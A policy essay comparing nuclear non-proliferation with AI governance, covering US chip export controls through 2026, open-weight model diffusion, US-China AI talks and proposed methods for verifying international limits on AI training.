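Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, thought Waltz paid too little attention to the organisations that handle the weapons. Deterrence is stable only if neither side attacks while the other is still building its force, enough weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody fires one by accident or without permission. Sagan argued that military organisations, left to themselves, often fail to meet these conditions because officers tend to favour preventive war, follow routines that make their forces easy to find, and hide safety problems. He documented near-accidents in the American arsenal, and thought new nuclear states with less money and weaker civilian control would do worse.

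Both could cite India and Pakistan, which fought around Kargil in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests. The bomb did not prevent war between them, but the fighting stayed limited. Craig and Ruzicka raise a more general objection to Waltz. He believed that a major war is always possible in a world without a government above its states. If so, they argue, spreading the bomb can only postpone that war and make it far worse.

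A new nuclear state also creates new pairs of countries that might fight a nuclear war. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more, whereas another thousand American warheads would add none. But most of these pairs have no serious quarrel, and some possible wars would be much larger than others. If a new nuclear state added a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a war that killed 10 million people, it would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. If an arms race added only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a war between the United States and Russia that killed a billion people, it would add 100,000. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and other plausible guesses would make the new state the greater danger.

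Sagan's worries about accidents and early instability seem better founded than Waltz's confidence, because Waltz's argument holds only if every new nuclear state always behaves carefully. Sagan's worries also apply to established powers, which have had near-accidents and have far more weapons to control.

### How each effort affects the other

Large arsenals have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons but have also made the nonproliferation treaty harder to improve. American guarantees to allies depend on American nuclear weapons, so very deep cuts might lead some allies to consider building their own. But Chase thinks the United States could reassure its allies with far fewer warheads, provided enough would survive an attack. Park's reaction to the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea also suggests that soldiers reassure allies more than stockpiles do.

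Many non-nuclear states resent these arsenals as a breach of Article VI. Craig and Ruzicka recall that President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, then agreed to an $85 billion modernisation programme that helped New START, a treaty limiting arsenals, through the Senate. They argue that such conduct does little harm while other countries feel secure, but would leave the nuclear powers with no moral argument if those countries felt threatened.

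Scheinman, a former American ambassador for non-proliferation, finds little evidence that disarmament itself slows the spread of nuclear weapons. Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes in the 1990s and 2000s, while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts. South Africa's disarmament, the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stricter inspections also came in the 1990s, but he does not think arms control caused them. The clearer link is diplomatic, because non-nuclear states have withheld support for new safeguards and limits on enrichment to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

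New entrants also affect the established arsenals. North Korea's missiles gave the United States a reason to leave the ABM Treaty and build national missile defences, and China cites those defences as a reason to enlarge its own force. North Korea's small arsenal has thus made limits on the three largest arsenals harder to negotiate, though it was not the only cause.

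## Chip controls, open models and new AI developers

American chip controls are the nearest thing in AI to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that developers use to train advanced models, and to the machines that make those chips. Like controls on centrifuge parts, these restrictions deny a buyer the few goods it cannot easily make for itself. But the suppliers group mostly tried, with the Soviet Union's help, to keep states from getting their first bomb, while the chip controls mainly target China, which already has some of the world's best AI developers.

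### The bottlenecks in making chips

A few companies control the hardest steps in making an AI chip. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe this supply chain in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the best chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make almost all of this memory. The United States added it and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

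The United States claims legal authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the United States can forbid TSMC to make certain chips for Chinese customers.

This supply chain is in some ways easier to control than the nuclear one. In the 1970s companies in several countries could sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, whereas only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But Horowitz and Kahn expect the advantage to be temporary. Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to learn to make the same goods, and export controls strengthen those reasons by keeping Nvidia out of the Chinese market.

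### From the 2022 rules to country tiers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the first broad chip controls in October 2022. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the aim shortly beforehand, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* notes that most earlier controls had covered weapons and the goods used to make them, usually in agreement with other governments. The new ones were unilateral, singled out China and covered essentially commercial products.

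The 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China powerful chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and began to measure a chip's processing power relative to its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Iraq had got around the nuclear suppliers' trigger list in a similar way.

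In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier and faced quotas. The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights.

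The quotas were partly a response to data centres abroad that served Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of the new capacity was for Chinese companies. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

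The tiers also angered some middle-tier countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had also divided countries into unequal classes, but its members had agreed to that and got something in return. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS kept its older controls on China but announced no replacement for the tiers.

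### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best. BIS had previously refused such sales by default. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains how it began to consider them case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and independent testers in the United States had to examine the chips. The government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

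The administration argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long warned that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. On this view, the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on slightly outdated American chips than if they fund a Chinese alternative. The risk is that even outdated chips are useful for training models if a developer has enough of them.

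By May 2026 the department had reportedly approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and was reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities. But in the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

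Pakistan and Iraq had gone to great lengths to buy what nuclear suppliers would not sell them, while China was turning away chips that the United States had agreed to sell. China's government apparently considered dependence on American chips a greater danger than slower progress for its AI companies. It could risk slower progress more easily because those companies had another way to use American chips.

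### The rules of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but apparently they could rent them. In 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

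Illegal diversion is harder to estimate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes one network that, according to the US Justice Department, smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be a little over 5,000 chips. This suggests that rental was the larger gap, unless many such networks went undetected.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close the rental gap, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

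- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the sales every month.
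- BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. An operator that starts to serve a large Chinese customer needs a licence even if it bought its chips years earlier, and operators that already served such customers had 90 days to get one. IAEA safeguards similarly apply to nuclear material after delivery, but international inspectors check compliance. The chip rule relies on companies to investigate their own customers and keep records.

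BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". To find a chip's score, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has the same processing speed. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips because its figure is for Nvidia's newer, faster ones. In May the United States had approved sales of up to 75,000 H200s to a single Chinese company, about 100 times the computing power that such a company can now rent without a licence. The two policies don't contradict each other, since both sales and rentals on this scale need a licence, but the government had become much more cautious within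 six months.

The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether it already had that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for all parts of the rule.

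The rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting. It came out on the day Trump left for Asia and took effect on the day he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion" and said it went against an understanding between the two countries, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

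Congress may go further. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. As introduced in the House, one would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for chip sales to China. Another would require exported chips to be tracked, and the third would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to match them. Congress wants to limit a president's freedom to put trade or diplomacy first, as it did with the sanctions laws of the 1970s.

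### China as both target and rival

The United States uses chip controls both to limit a rival and to keep the technology from newcomers, two tasks it kept separate during the Cold War. Once the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the United States could no longer keep it from getting one, and the two superpowers later worked together to restrain other countries. In AI, the United States is trying to keep the technology from China, although Chinese developers are already close to the frontier. China therefore has little reason to help enforce the controls, and it could weaken them by exporting its own chips or publishing its models.

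Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who supports non-proliferation for AI, would separate the two tasks again. In remarks reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he said that non-proliferation was not meant to restrict other superpowers, and that the United States might even want to coordinate with China on it. But the United States will find it harder to win China's cooperation while trying to keep China short of chips.

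The Cold War export controls most like the chip controls were those of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its Western European allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon extended the controls to China. Japan joined in 1952. CoCom met in Paris, operated without a treaty and kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed the consent of all the others. From 1975 the United States belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group alongside the Soviet Union, while still restricting advanced computer exports to it through CoCom.

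CoCom could not stop Soviet arsenals from growing, but it probably helped keep Soviet computers years behind Western ones. Nobody can say how much of that gap it caused, because central planning, secrecy and the decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines also held back the Soviet computer industry. Some important goods also got past CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making submarine propellers, and American officials said these helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

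The allies often disagreed about how strict to be. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The companies' governments told them to honour the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measure within months. The United States has the same difficulty with chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023, but China is a far more valuable customer than the Soviet Union was. Eastland reports that ASML expects to make about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue in China.

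CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its record suggests that allied controls can help keep a large rival behind for decades if the rival's own industry is weak. China has a much stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union had, and its companies can learn from models that anyone can download.

### How quickly capabilities spread

AI capabilities have spread much faster than nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb 15 years after the United States. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the gap was four to seven months on cyber tasks.

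These short gaps do not prove that chip controls have failed. Some developers of open-weight models are outside China, and Chinese developers have used many American chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Gomes takes this as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging. But DeepSeek trained its models on the chips with slower connections that Nvidia had sold legally until October 2023, so R1 is better evidence of the weakness of the first rules than of what strict controls could do. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia chips banned from export to China. If he is right, these models do not show what Chinese companies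 could achieve without such chips.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, helps developers catch up even when chips are scarce. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce most of the about 800,000 examples on which it trained six smaller models. One of them solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by the trial-and-error method used for R1. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models too. Companies can look for customers who collect outputs on a large scale, but they cannot sell access to a model without showing customers its outputs.

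The amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability also falls every year, as developers find better designs, data and training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been halving about every eight months for language models, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the level above which the 2025 rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable one with

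10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, if the requirement falls threefold a year

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ operations, if it falls sixfold a year

The 758 H100 chips at the limit of the November rule together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second if they run at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

| | Operations needed | Training time on 758 H100s |
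|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | more than 10 years |
| In three years, at threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 5 months |
| In three years, at sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 18 days |

A limit that stops a developer today may therefore fail to stop one from reaching the same capability three years later. The European Union's AI law has a similar problem, since it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In three years, developers could match today's 10²⁶-operation model using well under 10²⁵. Regulators could keep lowering their thresholds, but each reduction would cover more companies and more harmless uses.

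The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not shrunk in this way. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper than it was in the 1940s, but a weapon still takes kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A supplier that blocks a small enrichment plant today guards against much the same danger as in 1975.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that governments should not expect to contain AI as they contained the bomb. They accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, and that governments can restrict who trains the most advanced models by controlling compute. But they argue that governments lose this control once a developer publishes a model, because nobody can recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a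 border is much easier to notice than copying a model.

They also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military use, while the same AI system can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. They exaggerate how clear the nuclear line is. They say that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, but some countries reprocess spent fuel for reuse, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Iran came close to a bomb with plants it called civilian. The nuclear regime has therefore had to work with a blurred line too. Civilian and military uses of AI are still harder to tell apart, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but no such measurement separates a model for drug research from one for weapons.

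Private companies make control harder still. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built only two. They would focus on how states and companies behave, using risk assessments before release and international norms like those that already govern warships and activities in space. One of their precedents is the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Norms may be easier to achieve than containment, but they do little to stop a person or state that ignores them.

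Horowitz and Kahn add that the bomb's strategic value is binary, since even a crude one transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. In their AI Frontiers article, they say that export controls give a country "a window of time" before others catch up, and that what matters is how it uses that time.

That window may be worth having. Nuclear export controls also provided a delay rather than permanent safety, and some governments, such as Libya's, gave up before they had a bomb. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer and selected defenders could use a few months of exclusive access to fix many of them before criminals get a similar tool. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, but hospitals and power companies may take years to replace old equipment, so a four-month lead would help them little.

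A short delay is also more useful against a rival than against new entrants. Chip controls could succeed in keeping China behind even if it eventually matches every American model, provided it is always a few months late. But a four-month lag is close to failure if the aim is to stop a dangerous capability from ever reaching a small group or a weak state. Sullivan demanded the largest possible lead over a rival, and chip controls suit that aim better, because the compute needed at the frontier has kept growing even as the compute needed for older capabilities has fallen.

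### Could restricting open models reduce safety?

Some supporters of non-proliferation would restrict open-weight models as well as chips. The argument is that a company can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts while a model runs on its own servers, but permanently loses both powers once it publishes the weights.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make matters worse. Most countries cannot train a frontier model. He cites research that found only 39 countries host large public cloud facilities, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs. For countries that cannot train their own, an open-weight model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. He thinks that if Western governments restricted these models without offering an alternative, users would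 turn to informal copies or to providers outside Western rules, where nobody could monitor them.

He also points out that keeping weights secret does not stop users from removing a model's safety training, which is the weakness that worries supporters of restrictions. In 2024 researchers used as few as ten examples to undo the safety training of an open model and of a closed one, which they accessed through its developer's fine-tuning service. This is a good argument against treating closed models as safe. But a closed model's developer can still screen what customers submit or withdraw the service, which an open model's developer cannot do.

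The evidence that restrictions lead users to hide their activity is weaker. Gomes relies partly on chip smuggling, which shows that some buyers evade controls but not how many others comply. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using banned AI tools. Those were public tools run by companies, and how employees respond to a workplace rule is weak evidence of how people would respond to a ban on open models.

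His argument is strongest where good open models already exist, because a government cannot remove the copies people have. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and according to Singh, Chinese developers worry that this will happen. Restrictions could keep these models out of American companies and government offices, but they would not stop people elsewhere from using them, and American researchers might find it harder to study them.

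Restricting an unreleased model is different because the developer still holds the only copies. If the model is the first to have some dangerous ability, keeping its weights private could delay the spread of that ability until others reproduce it. According to 2026 estimates, that often takes less than a year, and any one developer can end the delay by publishing an equally capable model.

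## The United States and China: limits on a race between AI leaders

While the United States was tightening its chip controls in 2026, it was also talking to China about the dangers both countries' AI could create. The talks have so far produced a dialogue, a plan for an emergency channel and two spoken understandings. None of these limits how powerful a model either country may build or how quickly it may do so.

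### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

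The presidents adopted the idea at the White House later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. China said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

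The United States and China did not say what their AI dialogue is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Countries that warn each other of missile launches have an easier task, because everyone agrees on what a launch is and radar will detect it anyway. A government whose AI system had broken into foreign computers might not know about it for weeks, and reporting it would reveal a weakness in one of its best models.

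In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that senior officials were still contacting one another directly. The supply chain accord commits the United States and its partners to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry criticised exclusive groupings in response.

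### Human control and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

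The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems in its account, according to the Czech site Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations than that agreement, but China has not publicly confirmed it in those terms.

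Nobody has said what makes an operation "major" or how closely a human must be involved. Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If an AI system proposed 600 targets in an hour and one officer had to approve them all, the officer would have six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep human checks short.

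Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be hard from outside because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that attacks by itself, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update. During SALT, by contrast, the superpowers could at least watch each other's missiles release their warheads in test flights.

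Trump announced the other understanding in Washington on 20 November. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and added that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

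In early December Trump and Xi were preparing to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The two countries' armed forces had held talks in November on crisis communications and on unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

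### Calls to slow down together

Some of the pressure for limits comes from the companies building the technology. In July 2026 a letter from within the industry, "Pacing the Frontier", called on developers to slow down together. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Two of his competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

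Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the others need partners. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors and does little to slow the technology. Companies that agree to delay their products may break competition law. A government could remove both obstacles by imposing the same limit on every company in its country, but companies in the other country would then be free to overtake them.

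Trump refuses to slow AI development mainly because, he says, the United States cannot let China take the lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi's position is easier for a country that is behind, since a joint slowdown might help it catch up, much as a freeze on missile launchers suited the Soviet Union better in 1972 than it would have in 1964.

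The White House has preferred voluntary promises from American companies. On 3 December it met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which had signed an accord on internal controls in September. According to Sputnik, they promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, reports that each company must also convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors might give American officials a better view of what the companies are doing. But the accord does not cover Chinese developers, and China has no reason to trust auditors whom American companies choose and pay.

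Trump's objection is a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a limit that also binds China. For such a limit to satisfy him, the United States would need to know that China was complying.

### What an inspector would need to see

The easiest thing to limit is probably the number of operations used to train a model. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so over 100 days it performs about 3.4 × 10²¹. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take

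10²⁶ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Satellites can find a data centre that large, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists other methods that don't need the suspected country's permission, such as studying its electricity use and customs records. But a data centre used to answer customers' questions or store their files may draw as much power as one used to train a forbidden model. Satellites cannot tell the two apart, just as they could not count the warheads under a missile's cover.

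An inspector inside the building could count the chips, see how they are connected and examine records of their activity. If the agreement limited what models can do, the inspector would also have to test them. Each step exposes more secrets. The records could reveal a company's training methods, its customers' data and its work for the army or intelligence services. The layout of the power and cooling systems would help a saboteur. The most valuable secret is the model weights, which an inspector might copy, whereas START inspectors who counted covered warheads could not take one with them.

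The transparency-security trade-off may therefore be worse for AI than it was for missiles. In the example used earlier for SALT, a cheater had a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and monitors had to catch at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance rises to 15 per cent and everything else stays the same, Coe and Vaynman's condition becomes

[0.15 + 0.85*τ*] × 10 ≥ 0.15 × 60 − 1

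so *τ* must be at least 0.76. A security ceiling of 0.6, which allowed a deal in the original example, would now rule one out. In AI the cheater's chance is likely to rise over time, because as training becomes more efficient, a smaller hidden data centre will do.

### Ways to check without seeing everything

Researchers have looked for methods that would answer an inspector's question while keeping the rest secret. The simplest would show where chips are. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, propose that trusted servers send each chip a message and time its reply. Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds in each direction, and nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

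2 × 300 km = 600 km

The chip must be within 600 kilometres of Singapore, so it cannot be in mainland China, about 2,000 kilometres away. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer, as long as a secret key inside the chip proves which chip is replying. Brass and Aarne think that existing chips such as the H100 could probably support this location check after a software update. That makes it the proposal closest to being ready, but it shows only where a chip is, and a chip in a permitted place can still train a forbidden model. The check also depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. China is building its own chips, and its government already suspects American ones of hidden vulnerabilities.

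*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what the chips are being used for. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep a record of each training run, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could gather a large undeclared stock. An inspector would later pick some chips and check that their snapshots match the declared runs by repeating short stretches of training on a computer that both sides trust. The developer would not have to hand over its model.

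The method relies on the fact that a large run occupies many chips for a long time. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, and an inspector checked 300 chips at random, the probability of finding at least one of the 1,000 would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Shavit presents the design as a set of unsolved technical problems, including how to prove that a training record is genuine. Changes in AI since 2023 have added another problem by making training harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the good answers, and generating those answers looks much like serving customers.

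*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines several checks. Security features in the chips would record their work, separate devices attached to the chips would provide two further checks, and three methods would rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all of them, so no single check has to be perfect. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but that many of the devices still have to be built and tested against a determined opponent. The attached devices have a political advantage over features built into the chips because the United States and China could design and inspect them together.

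The United States and China therefore could not yet verify a limit on training to the standard of START. They could begin with modest steps, such as declaring their largest data centres. Neither country could be sure that the other had declared everything, so these steps would be useful mainly as practice, as the data exchanges in SALT II were.

### Distinguishing military from civilian uses

AI would be hard to limit even with better instruments, according to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they ask what makes some easier to control than others. They focus on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

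Inspectors can catch a violation with a little monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses look different, but they need to see much more when the uses look alike. If the technology exists only in a few isolated plants, a country can give inspectors that access without revealing much else. If it is widespread, the same inspections expose companies and military units that have nothing to do with the agreement. A technology with one of these problems may still be controllable, but one with both leaves very little room for an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies on both measures and found that the record of arms control strongly supported the theory.

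| | Can an outsider distinguish military from civilian use? | How far has it spread through the economy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles and their silos | Easily, since they have no civilian use | Hardly at all |
| Uranium enrichment | Partly, by measuring the level of enrichment | A few plants in a small number of countries |
| AI chips and data centres | Barely, since the same chips serve both | Across most industries |
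| AI models | Barely, since the same weights can serve both | Across most industries, and onto personal computers |

Nuclear weapons are near the favourable end of both scales, and AI is near the unfavourable end. Enrichment is in between, which fits the mixed record of controls on it.

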